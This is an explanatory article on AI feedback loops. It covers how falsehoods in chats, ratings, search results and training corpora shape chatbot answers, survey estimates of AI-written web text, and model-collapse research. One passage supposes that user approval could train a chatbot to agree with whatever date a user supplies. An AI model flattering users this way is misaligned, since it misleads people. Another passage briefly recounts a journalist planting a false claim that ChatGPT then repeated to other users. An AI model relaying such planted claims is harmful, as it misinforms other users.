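# AI feedback loops: training on AI-generated data and how users' falsehoods change chatbot answers

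## What a language model learns from and where its answers come from

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers train the models largely on text from the web, which now includes chatbot output, so each new generation learns in part from what earlier models produced. This is one feedback loop. In another, someone states a falsehood in a chat or on a web page, and a chatbot later repeats it to someone else.

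Misinformation, in the broad sense, is false information whatever the intent behind it. Disinformation is false information that somebody spreads knowing it to be false. Usage varies, and the Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* reserves "mis-information" for falsehoods that people share without meaning harm and "dis-information" for those they knowingly share to cause it. The Council's *Resisting disinformation* acknowledges that the boundary is hard to draw. The distinction hardly matters when training a language model, because training uses only the words, so an honest mistake has the same effect as a lie in the same words. Intent matters more for quantity, because a propaganda operation can put out thousands of pages where a mistaken person might write one.

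### Prediction, distributions and samples

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates prediction with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." "Right", "around" and "back" would all fit. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark). Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers.

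A language model also answers questions by predicting the next word. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a sentence that breaks off just before the name of the actress who played Rose in *Titanic*. The most likely continuation is her name, which answers the question of who played Rose. But no step in the procedure checks the name against the facts, so if the training text mostly named the wrong actress, the wrong name would be the most likely continuation.

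A distribution is the full set of possible continuations with their probabilities. Suppose that for the sentence above, the probabilities are 70% for "right", 20% for "around", 9% for "back" and 1% for "east". A sample is a set of draws from the distribution, and a sample of a hundred will contain "right" about seventy times. "East" is in the tail, the region of rare cases. The chance that it never appears in a hundred draws is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. Someone who estimated the probabilities by counting words in a sample without "east" would put its probability at zero, and no later sample drawn from that estimate could contain it.

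In a sample of a thousand, "east" is almost certain to appear. But a word with a probability of 0.1% is about as likely to be missing as "east" was before, so a larger sample shifts the problem to rarer words without removing it. Unusual words, obscure facts and minority styles all have low probabilities, and their disappearance over repeated rounds of training is one form of what researchers call model collapse.

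### What changes the model and what changes one answer

A model consists mostly of parameters, a very large set of numbers that determine its predictions. They start out more or less random. During training, the model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which also released the training data. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Next came "midtraining", on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question-and-answer pairs, and then a shorter stage on long documents. Together these stages took over 90% of the computing and produced a model that continues text well but does not yet behave like an assistant.

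The model learns that behaviour during post-training. The Olmo team first trained the model to imitate example answers, then to favour the better answer in each of many pairs. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts, an automatic procedure scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Each stage changes the model's parameters, so it can change the answers that all users of the finished model receive.

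After training, a company normally freezes the model's parameters and puts it into service. Its answers can still vary with the context window, the text the model works from while answering. This text includes the conversation so far, any documents the user has pasted in, and a "system prompt" of instructions that the company adds to each conversation. In the larger Olmo models, the context window holds about 65,000 tokens.

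The software developer Simon Willison has quoted an example from the system prompt of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5, a notice about a suspension connected with export controls. The suspension happened after the model's training data ended, so the parameters contain nothing about it. The chatbot can confirm the suspension only when the notice is in the prompt.

Web search also works through the context window. The chatbot's software sends a query to a search engine and copies passages from the results into the window, and the model writes its answer from them. A web page can therefore affect answers in two ways, through training and through search. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes a control for website owners and lists the training of Gemini models and "grounding", Google's word for supplying answers with retrieved material, as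 different uses of a page.

### How a corpus is made

Most of the text for pretraining comes from crawling, in which software follows links and saves the pages it finds. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, has done this since 2008 and publishes the results for free about once a month. Its October 2026 release held 2.16 billion pages. A Mozilla Foundation study that Common Crawl cites found that at least 64% of 47 large language models from 2019 to 2023 were trained on filtered Common Crawl data.

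Developers don't train models on the raw archive. Software first extracts the main text of each page and discards menus and formatting code. Developers then cut the text down in a long process, which for Olmo 3 went as follows.

| Stage | Documents left |
|---|---|
| 104 Common Crawl releases, up to the end of 2024 | 252.6 billion |
| Rules against spam, adult sites, odd lengths, internal repetition and languages other than English | 38.8 billion |
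| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of long repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Selection and mixing by topic and quality | 3.15 billion |

In the last step, the Olmo team sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics and 20 bands of quality, and trained many small models on different blends to predict which would work best. Good pages can appear several times in the final mix. One scheme that Ettinger and colleagues plot drops the worst 40% of a topic and includes the best 5% seven times. Web pages supplied 76.1% of the tokens in the mix, academic PDFs and code made up most of the rest, and Wikipedia made up 0.04%.

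Other teams order the steps differently. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes removing exact copies first, which cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and then blocking spam and adult sites, which left 39.1 billion. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports similar steps for Common Crawl pages up to October 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release.

None of the steps the Olmo team lists for web pages checks whether a statement is true or whether a person wrote it. The developers judge a page's "quality" by how closely it resembles texts they picked as good examples. Those included plain-language explanations from Reddit and two collections of chatbot conversations, while the bad examples came from a general sample of the web. A fluent explanation with a wrong date would presumably score well, and so would a page that a chatbot wrote.

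Removing duplicates gives some protection against repeated falsehoods, but unevenly. If a hundred sites copy a false article word for word, about one copy remains after duplicates are removed, but if each site rewrites the article, all hundred versions may remain. A single false sentence repeated across a hundred otherwise different pages stays in all of them, because the Olmo procedure for removing repeated passages ignores any shorter than 500 bytes, or roughly eighty words.

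### Four routes for one false sentence

Suppose the lighthouse at Cape Orrin, a made-up place, was first lit in 1871, but someone wrongly believes it was 1791.

If a user types "the Cape Orrin lighthouse dates from 1791" into a chat, the sentence enters the model's context window and may affect the replies that follow. The model's parameters do not change. Only that user sees any effect, and it normally ends with the conversation, although some chatbots save notes about a user and use them in later conversations.

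Now suppose the chatbot goes along with 1791 and the user clicks the thumbs-up button. The company may keep that rating. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) says the company may train on a chat if the user sends feedback on it or otherwise allows it. The summary also lists "preference data" (judgements about which answers are better) among the materials for reinforcement learning. Anthropic also hires workers to make such judgements. Training on a rating makes answers like the approved one slightly more probable for every user of the resulting model, until the company retrains or replaces it. One thumbs-up probably wouldn't determine which date the model gives for the lighthouse, but many such ratings could more plausibly produce a general habit, such as going along with whatever date the user supplies.

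Publishing the sentence online reaches other people more directly. Once a search engine lists the page, a chatbot that searches the web can retrieve it for anyone who asks about the lighthouse, without being trained on it. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that a BBC journalist showed how little effort this can take by getting ChatGPT to present him to other users as a hot-dog-eating champion, a title he had made up.

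However, chatbots do not repeat everything they find. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They asked chatbots and the AI summaries that appear above search results about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, while the summaries did worse.

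A chatbot can find the page through search for as long as it is online and ranks well for the question. Taking the page down should prevent this, unless there are copies elsewhere. Publishing a correction is less dependable. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake images and false claims in circulation, and received misinformation both before and after it published articles about those images and claims.

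If the page also ends up in a training corpus, the sentence can change the model's parameters and affect even people who never use web search. The effect lasts as long as the model does, and possibly longer, because companies build new models on older ones. Google gives January 2025 as the knowledge cutoff of Gemini 3 Pro, which means its training data contains little or nothing about later events. Google also states that each later model in the family, up to Gemini 3.5 Flash, builds on Gemini 3 Pro, so anything false that Gemini 3 Pro learned could pass to all of them.

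Deleting the page doesn't undo this either. Common Crawl never alters its raw files, so a developer who starts a new corpus years later can pick up the same sentence again.

The sentence appears in only one of billions of documents. If two hundred other pages give 1871, the model should still be more likely to answer 1871. The sentence is more worrying if the lighthouse is so obscure that hardly any other page mentions it.

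### Where the two loops meet

AI-written pages can enter training data the same way other web pages do. For example, a travel site might publish an article about northern lighthouses without saying that a chatbot wrote it. Common Crawl would save the page within a month or two. The article would pass the filters because it is in good English, of ordinary length, and not a duplicate, and a later model would train on it. This loop matters even if the article has no errors, because it adds another page of a chatbot's habitual phrasing to the text that later models learn from.

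Developers also train models on model output on purpose. About 58% of the tokens in Olmo 3's midtraining come from sources that Ettinger and colleagues label as synthetic. Anthropic says it trained Claude Fable 5.1 partly on synthetic data from other models. The important difference from the travel article is that the developer knows where this data came from and can check or discard it before training.

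A user's falsehood can reach search results and training data once somebody publishes a chatbot answer that repeats it. Suppose our mistaken enthusiast asks for a blog post about Cape Orrin and mentions 1791 in the request. The chatbot includes the date, and the enthusiast posts the result. The page is written by AI, but its error came from a human. Search engines can show it to other people that week. A later model may train on the page and give the date to another user, who then puts it on a new page that looks like a second, independent source.

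Flashcards made from Reddit posts make up 5.9% of the tokens in Olmo 3's midtraining data. A wrong date in a post might become the answer on a flashcard, possibly without the reply that corrected it.

Both loops can affect a single commercial model. The European Union requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these must cover scraped pages, user data and synthetic data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl and pages collected by the company's own crawler up to about May 2026. It also says that OpenAI may train on conversations from products such as ChatGPT, subject to users' settings and opt-outs, and that the earlier models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 generated synthetic data for this one. The text totals more than 10 trillion tokens, but OpenAI does not break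 this down by source or estimate how many of the crawled pages were written by chatbots.

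## How much AI-written text is on the web

OpenAI gives no estimate, but anyone can download pages from Common Crawl. Researchers look for AI text in them with detectors, programs that estimate from word choice and sentence structure whether a language model wrote a passage. The share they find ranges from 10% to 50%, mostly because some teams count all pages while others count only new websites or new articles.

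### One page in ten, or one in three

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center, sampled 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl releases between January 2021 and July 2026. Open Pangram, a free detector, scored each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI). The study counted pages that scored at least 0.2, which can include pages that a person wrote and a chatbot then heavily edited. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages reached this threshold.

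The rise has been steepest on commercial sites. These are Pew's six-month averages:

| Domain | Early 2022 | Early 2024 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.08% | 3.76% | 9.35% |
| .org | 0.68% | 2.00% | 4.59% |
| .edu | 0.51% | 1.70% | 1.03% |
| .gov | 0.39% | 1.42% | 0.76% |

The apparent fall on government sites since 2024 is weak evidence of a real decline, because the samples contained only 328 and 669 government pages, and the detector flagged about five pages in each sample.

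The detector flagged 35% of the pages in the Pew team's July 2026 sample that were dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This is compatible with 10% overall because a crawler also collects many older pages. If the detector flags 1% of those, the total would be roughly 10% when recent pages make up about 26% of the sample.

The 35% figure is less certain. According to the Pew Research Center's description of its methods, only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date in their code. That leaves at most 1,500 of the 10,000 pages, and some of those are old. They also aren't a random selection; if they were, several hundred would be enough for a decent estimate. Blogs and news sites probably include dates more often than shops do, and blog posts may be where people use chatbots most. If so, the true share among all recent pages is below 35%.

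### New websites and new articles

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026), Dolezal, Alam and colleagues estimated that about 35% of new websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. They used the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages, and aimed to draw 10,000 addresses for each month from August 2022 to May 2025, with no more than one per site. They took the earliest saved copy of each, kept English pages whose longest paragraph had at least 100 words, and ran that paragraph through Pangram's commercial AI detector.

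The match with Pew's figure is partly luck, because the Internet Archive sample ends 14 months earlier and gives a florist's new site the same weight as a newspaper's. The sample avoids the problem of missing dates because the Archive records when it first saved each address, but an old page that the Archive found late would be counted as new.

Graphite, a marketing agency, gets a higher figure by counting only articles. Its study *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026) averaged the results of three detectors on 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl. Mostly AI-generated articles made up 36% of new articles a year after ChatGPT's launch and 48% after two years, and the share has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* attributes most of the gap between the studies to their samples, because Pew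 also counted forums, home pages and category pages, where people have less use for a chatbot.

The AI share of the whole web can keep growing after the share among new articles levels off. As long as half of new articles are AI-written and most old ones are not, each month's additions raise the overall share. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Visokay, Pan and colleagues found that growth sped up from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since then. A steady flow of articles wouldn't explain the acceleration. Perhaps AI text is spreading to product pages and small business sites, which Graphite's sample leaves out.

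People who search the web see less AI text than these counts suggest. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* covers the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 searches in June 2025. Graphite's detector classified 86% of the articles there as human-written, along with 82% of the articles that ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity cited. Only 7% of the articles ranked first on Google were AI-generated. Graphite suspects the plateau happened because publishers noticed these poor rankings. That is plausible but unproven, and sites that publish AI articles in bulk may rank low for other reasons.

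Even when AI-written sites are a small share of search results, most searches can return at least one. In *DeGenTWeb* (2026), He, Ardi and colleagues looked for sites written mostly by machine. In Bing's results for 10,000 how-to searches in 2025, 13.6% of the sites they could classify were of this kind. About two-thirds of the searches returned at least one such site in the top 20 results.

These figures are all far below the 90% by 2026 that a Europol report forecast in 2022, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

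### Effects on the web

Dolezal and colleagues also tested six suspected effects of AI text. For each effect, they computed a measure for every monthly sample and checked whether it correlated with the AI share. The p-value in the table is the chance of a correlation at least that strong if the two were unrelated, and the team counted a p-value below 0.05 as support for the effect.

| Suspected effect | Measure | Correlation | p-value |
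|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower range of ideas | Similarity in meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| More falsehoods | Share of checked claims that evidence contradicted | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| More cheerful tone | Share of pages with positive sentiment | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
| Fewer links to sources | Outbound links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 |
| More padding | How far software could compress the text | −0.02 | 0.89 |
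| More uniform style | Overlap in three-character sequences | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The data supported only the narrower range of ideas and the more cheerful tone. Correlations over 33 months are weak evidence by themselves, because anything else that changed steadily over that period would also correlate with the AI share. But a direct comparison also supports both findings. The AI pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than the other pages, and their average positive-sentiment score was about twice as high. The similarity matters for training because a less varied corpus contains fewer of the rare cases that a model is most likely to lose.

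The result on style conflicts with the view of 83% of the American adults in the team's survey, who agreed that individual styles were giving way to a generic voice. But overlap in three-character sequences is a crude measure of style, and Bestvater and colleagues did find particular habits spreading. On pages dated after ChatGPT's release, em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words between early 2023 and early 2026, and phrases of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled but remained rare.

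The study's finding on falsehoods rests on a small sample. A language model extracted up to five factual claims from each page, and 50 paid annotators each checked the claims from five pages. That makes at most 250 pages over 33 months, or seven or eight a month. A sample this small could easily miss a real increase in errors, so the study gives little evidence either way on whether AI text has made the web less accurate.

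### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text. If the rates of both errors are known, it is possible to correct the total without knowing which pages the detector got wrong. The flagged pages consist of the AI pages it catches and the human pages it flags by mistake:

observed share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

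Solving for the true share gives what statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

For Pew's July 2026 sample, the observed share is 10%. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, when almost no web text was AI-written, so 1% can serve as the false-positive rate. The detection rate has to be assumed. Visokay and colleagues report that Open Pangram caught 72% of the fully AI-generated texts in an English benchmark, which gives

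(0.10 − 0.01) / (0.72 − 0.01) = 0.127

or about 13%. They set the detector's threshold differently from Pew, so the 72% may not carry over. If the detector caught 95% of AI pages, the answer would be 9.6%, and if it caught only half, 18%.

Correcting for detector errors can also lower an estimate. Graphite estimated that the detector in its search study wrongly flagged 4.2% of human-written articles and missed 0.6% of AI-generated ones. Adjusting for both error rates lowers the estimated share of AI-generated Google results from 14% to about 10%.

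The false-positive rate used to correct an estimate has to match the kind of page. Correcting Pew's 0.76% for government sites with a 1% rate would give a negative share. Open Pangram flagged only about 0.3% of .gov pages from before ChatGPT, and using that rate gives a corrected share of 0.6%.

Visokay and colleagues applied a much more elaborate version of this correction to 5.1 million pages in many languages. They estimated false-positive rates from 30 Common Crawl releases from before 2022, with separate rates for different languages, page lengths and types of site, and allowed for the detectors' accuracy to change after that. For August 2026, they estimate that 23.6% of pages contain AI-generated or AI-edited text. For English-only pages, the estimate is 32.8%, over three times Pew's figure.

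Much of that gap comes from which pages each team counted. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, such as login and navigation pages, while Pew kept them. Visokay and colleagues calculate that if these pages were included, their detector would flag between 13% and 19% of all English pages, which narrows but does not close the gap.

The estimate's margin of error, from 22.9% to 24.4%, is probably too narrow. In recent releases, Binoculars, a second detector used on the English pages, flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on Open Pangram. Pew Research Center compared Open Pangram with the same company's commercial detector on 62,370 pages and found that they agreed on 96%. Much of that agreement would be expected by chance, because both detectors class most pages as human. On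 a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.61.

### From the web to a training corpus

Even a perfect count of AI pages on the web would not give the share of AI text in a model's training data, partly because much of that data is older. Olmo 3, for example, pools Common Crawl releases only up to the end of 2024. The growth rates from Visokay and colleagues imply that about 11% of eligible pages had AI text in January 2025, and releases from before 2022 had almost none, so the share in the pooled archive must have been lower than 11%. Removing duplicates then raises the share somewhat, because an old page that Common Crawl saved fifty times is reduced to one copy. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) describes experiments on a pool of pages from before 2023, which probably contains little AI text, and predicts that AI text will make up a growing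 share of Common Crawl.

Filtering also changes the share of AI text. *DeGenTWeb* started with 50 million pages from Common Crawl. Of these, 32% had at least 200 tokens of English text, 27% also passed a quality filter designed for training data, and 21% remained after pages that mostly repeated others on the same site were removed. Filters like these tend to favour long pages, which more often contain AI text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 30% of pages with at least 300 words contain AI text, compared with 15% of pages with fewer than 150. Dropping short pages would therefore increase the AI share of the remaining pages.

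The effect of quality filters on the amount of AI text in training data is harder to predict. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) describes how the corpus FineWeb-Edu uses a small model, trained on ratings from the language model Llama-3-70B, to score pages for educational value. Such a filter might keep tidy explanations written by a chatbot but drop advertisements written by one. Some developers may also try to remove AI text with a detector.

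The share of AI text in a training corpus also depends on how much weight the developer gives each source. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 11.6% of pages contain AI text on the sites with the most links from other important sites, such as those of the European Union and Harvard, compared with 27.5% on the least connected sites, which include many small businesses and personal pages. A corpus that favours prominent sites would contain less AI text than a random sample of the web. Repeating the "best" pages several times, as the Olmo team did, could raise or lower the share, depending on whether people or AI wrote those pages.

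Much training text comes from outside the crawled web, so surveys of the web do not count it. Companies license books and news archives, many of which are older than chatbots, and developers deliberately add synthetic data. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), for example, describes a Portuguese corpus that includes documents the developers generated with three Qwen2.5 models to cover subjects where web text was scarce or poor.

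These choices can greatly change how much of a corpus is AI-written, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that web pages make up 76% of a corpus, as in Olmo 3, that they are all English pages from August 2026, and that nothing else in the corpus is AI-written. If the AI-written share of the web text is the same as the AI-written share of pages (32.8%), about 25% of the corpus is AI-written (0.76 × 32.8%). If the web pages were from before 2023 instead, the share would be close to zero. Doubling the size of each corpus with synthetic documents would raise these shares to about 62% and 50%.

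## How repeated training on model output loses information

Researchers first studied how AI-written training text affects later models in an extreme case, where each model trains only on the previous model's output. No commercial developer is known to train models this way, but the case is simple enough for researchers to calculate the effects exactly.

### The loop

The procedure has four steps:

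1. Collect a set of real data.
2. Fit a model to the data, which means choosing parameters that bring the model's distribution close to it.
3. Draw a new set of data from the model.
4. Return to step 2, using the new data in place of the old.

Each round of training produces a new generation of the model. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) treats fitting as deterministic and sampling as random, so two runs that start from the same real data can produce different models.

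The best-known study of the loop is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024). They treat each new dataset as a mixture of data from the newest model (share α), the distribution behind the previous dataset (share β) and the original distribution (share γ). In their main proofs, they set β and γ to zero, so all the data comes from the newest model. These proofs therefore don't cover loops that keep some real data. The journal first printed the condition as α and γ being zero, which Shumailov and colleagues corrected in their *Author Correction* (2025).

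### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues trace the losses to three kinds of error. The main one, statistical approximation error, arises because every sample is finite. Some rare items will be missing by chance, and others will appear too often. The error shrinks as the sample grows and would vanish with an infinite sample.

Functional expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the distribution of the data. For example, if someone fits a single bell curve to the times of bus journeys, which peak in the morning and evening, the curve will peak around the early afternoon, when fewer people travel. More data would not fix this. If this were the only error, it would occur only in the first generation, because the second model would be fitting a single bell curve to data that came from one.

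The third kind, functional approximation error, comes from the training procedure. Even with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent it, the training algorithm may produce poor parameter values, or the quantity it optimises may differ slightly from what the developer wants.

These errors can offset or amplify one another. A more flexible model can fit the real distribution more closely, but it can also fit noise in its training sample, and the next generation then learns that noise as if it were part of the real distribution.

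### How a rare item disappears

The error from finite sampling is the easiest to isolate. Consider a model that only counts words and uses each word's share of the sample as its probability. A word with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has about a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) of being missing from a sample of 1,000 words. Like "east" in the earlier example, a missing word is lost permanently, because the model gives it a probability of zero and never produces it for the next model to learn from.

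If the word does appear, it may appear once, twice or five times, and that count sets its probability in the next generation. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) calculates how long a word survives this process. Its formula gives the following upper limits on the chance of losing a word when every generation draws 1,000 words. The limits are close to exact for rare words.

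| Occurrences in the original 1,000 words | Lost after 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | below 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | practically 0% | practically 0% | 14% |

The time it takes to lose a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original data.

In the end only one word is left. A word's expected share in the next sample equals its share in the current one, so its average share over many runs never changes. But in any single run, the share keeps changing until the word has either vanished or filled the whole sample. A word that starts with a share of 1 in 1,000 must therefore take over, on average, in one run out of a thousand and vanish in the other 999.

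Reducing everything to a single item takes a very long time when the sample is large. Suresh and colleagues also tested models that count short sequences of words, using Wikipedia text and producing a million tokens per generation. The loss of rare items followed their formula closely, but reaching a single item would take on the order of a million generations. They conclude that frequent words and phrases may survive a very large number of generations.

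A rare fact is much more likely to be lost. If only one page gives 1871 as the date of the Cape Orrin lighthouse, and each new corpus is drawn at random, with replacement, from the last one and is the same size, the chance of losing the date in the first round is about 37%, whether the corpus has a thousand pages or a billion.

Unlike a model that only counts, a real language model gives every possible token at least a tiny probability, so a lost word could in principle return. A lost date is harder to recover, because a model that was never trained on it could produce it only by chance.

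### How a bell curve narrows

The second example uses a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Two numbers describe it: the mean, which is its centre, and the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

A common way to fit the curve is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. For a Gaussian, the fitted mean is the sample mean, and the fitted variance is the average squared distance of the points from it. This variance is slightly too small on average, because the points are closer overall to their own mean than to the true mean.

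With n points, the expected variance is (1 − 1/n) times the true one. The same factor applies each time the loop repeats, so after t generations

expected variance = (1 − 1/n)^t × original variance

With 100 points and 100 generations, this is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37% of the original variance.

The standard remedy for the shortfall is to divide the sum of squared distances by n − 1 instead of n. This makes the estimator unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, so the expected variance never changes. But the curve still collapses, because the variance itself goes to zero with probability 1, as Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, and Shumailov's team both proved.

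This happens because the errors multiply. If a quantity rises or falls by 50% in each round with equal probability, its expected value never changes. But one rise and one fall leave it at 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of its starting value, so most long runs shrink towards zero, while a few very large values keep the average unchanged. The fitted variance behaves the same way, with much smaller steps.

Removing the estimator's bias slows the collapse but doesn't prevent it. With 100 points per generation, half of all runs with the unbiased estimator have less than about 36% of the original variance left after 100 generations. Under maximum likelihood, the median is about 13%, well below the mean of 37%.

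Each refit also moves the mean by a random amount, and these shifts do not cancel out. After 100 generations with the unbiased estimator, the mean is typically one original standard deviation from where it started. The shifts become smaller as the curve narrows, and the loop ends with a spike away from the original mean.

Larger samples delay the loss. Suresh and colleagues show that the number of generations needed for a given amount of narrowing grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, n. The variance can avoid collapse if the sample also grows from one generation to the next, but Ott proves that this happens only if the sample size grows faster than in proportion to the number of generations. For example, if the sample starts at 100 points and doubles each generation, the expected variance under maximum likelihood never falls below about 98% of the original.

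### Early and late collapse

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two stages of model collapse. In early model collapse, the model starts to lose information about the tails of the distribution. In late model collapse, it settles on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variance.

The early stage is easy to overlook because a test made up mostly of common cases would hardly detect it. Suppose the bell curve's variance has fallen to 37% of its original value and its mean has not moved. Values near the mean are still common, with about 90% of new values lying within one original standard deviation of it, compared with 68% before. But values more than three original standard deviations away are much rarer, occurring about once in 1.4 million draws, compared with about once in 370 before.

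Ott notes that at least eight definitions of model collapse are in circulation, and shows that two of them give different results for the Gaussian loop with a fixed sample size. The loop collapses if the term means that the variance goes to zero. But if it means that the distance from the original distribution grows without limit, an individual run does not collapse, because its distance eventually settles at a finite value. Shumailov's team proved that the average distance over all possible runs does grow without limit, but this is because of rare runs with enormous errors.

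### A small language model over nine generations

For their main experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data. They chose this over training a model from scratch, citing the environmental cost.

The researchers measured the results by perplexity, which indicates how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual token. A model with a perplexity of 34 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 on wikitext2 before fine-tuning and 34 after training on the real text.

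To make the next dataset, the team cut the original training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. They trained the next model on these continuations, which together were the same size as the original dataset. They repeated this for nine generations after the first model and ran each version of the experiment five times.

In the first version, later generations received no original training text, and each round of training passed over the data five times. Perplexity on real Wikipedia text worsened by 20 to 28 points, which implies a final value between 54 and 62. The models still predicted Wikipedia much better than OPT-125m had before any fine-tuning.

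The second version added a random 10% of the original data to each generation and used ten passes. Performance declined only slightly. Keeping some real data very probably helped, but the experiment does not isolate its effect because the number of passes also changed.

The team then used the first fine-tuned model to measure how probable the text from later generations was. A growing share was highly probable, which indicates a loss of variety. A growing number of passages were also so improbable that the first model would hardly ever have written them. The later models were losing real but unusual text and adding their own mistakes.

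Shumailov and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt about medieval church towers. The first model continued it with a muddled passage about revival architecture. The next placed a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. By the fifth generation the output was a list of languages, and by the ninth it was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Because much of the text was repetitive, the team also tried penalising repetition. This made the results worse. The penalty led the models to use less suitable words, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

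The prompts always came from real Wikipedia text, even in the runs without original training data, which must have kept the output closer to the original than a fully closed loop would. However, the models wrote their continuations by beam search, which follows several promising continuations at once (five here) and keeps the most probable. Beam search favours typical text from the start, unlike random sampling, so part of the lost variety probably came from this method of generating text.

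The experiment showed in 2024 that the loop can damage a language model within a few generations. It is much weaker evidence of how large the effect is today, because OPT-125m was tiny even by 2024 standards and developers do not train each new model only on the previous model's continuations of one small dataset.

### Image models and the cost of choosing typical output

Alemohammad and colleagues studied what happens when image models are deliberately made to favor typical output. They named the resulting decline Model Autophagy Disorder (MAD), by analogy with mad cow disease, which spread when farmers fed cattle the remains of other cattle.

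People who generate images usually pick the best-looking results or use a setting that keeps the output close to typical images. The team represented this preference with a number λ between 0 and 1. When λ is 1, images are drawn at random, and lower values give more typical images with less variety.

They used two models, training each from scratch in every generation:

- StyleGAN2, an image generator, started with 70,000 photographs of faces.
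- A diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise, started with 60,000 handwritten digits.

Later generations trained on the same number of synthetic images. The team measured quality by precision, roughly the share of generated images that are close to some real image, and variety by recall, roughly the share of real images that are close to some generated one. They also used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the overall statistics of the real and generated images. A higher value means a worse match.

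When λ was 1, quality and variety fell, and the distance from the real images increased. Faint cross-hatching on the faces grew stronger with each generation. By the tenth generation, the handwritten digits were illegible.

With λ at 0.7 for faces and 0.5 for digits, quality improved, but variety fell faster than before, and the overall distance from the real images still increased. In a longer run with λ at 0.8, the digits remained readable, but the model eventually produced nearly the same image every time for each digit. Someone inspecting the images one at a time might have thought the later models were better.

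A preference for typical output can destroy variety long before finite sampling would. In the Gaussian example, setting λ below 1 multiplies the variance by λ in every generation. At λ = 0.8, about 11% of the original variance remains after ten generations, however large the sample. Finite sampling with 70,000 points would remove less than 0.02% of a bell curve's variance over the same number of generations.

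This comparison also raises doubts about why the unbiased image models deteriorated so quickly. Alemohammad and colleagues attribute the drift to the finite number of training images. That must be part of the cause, and sampling errors matter more for images because they are far more complicated than a bell curve. But the cross-hatching looks like a systematic flaw, and the team suggest that it may be a fingerprint of the model's architecture. If so, the model's limitations also contributed, and more images would not have removed them.

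The team also ran loops that kept all 70,000 original photographs and added the output of every earlier generation. The same problems appeared, but more slowly. By the sixth generation, real photographs made up only a sixth of the training set. When the team supplied new real images in every generation, performance settled at a stable level that did not depend on how good the first model was.

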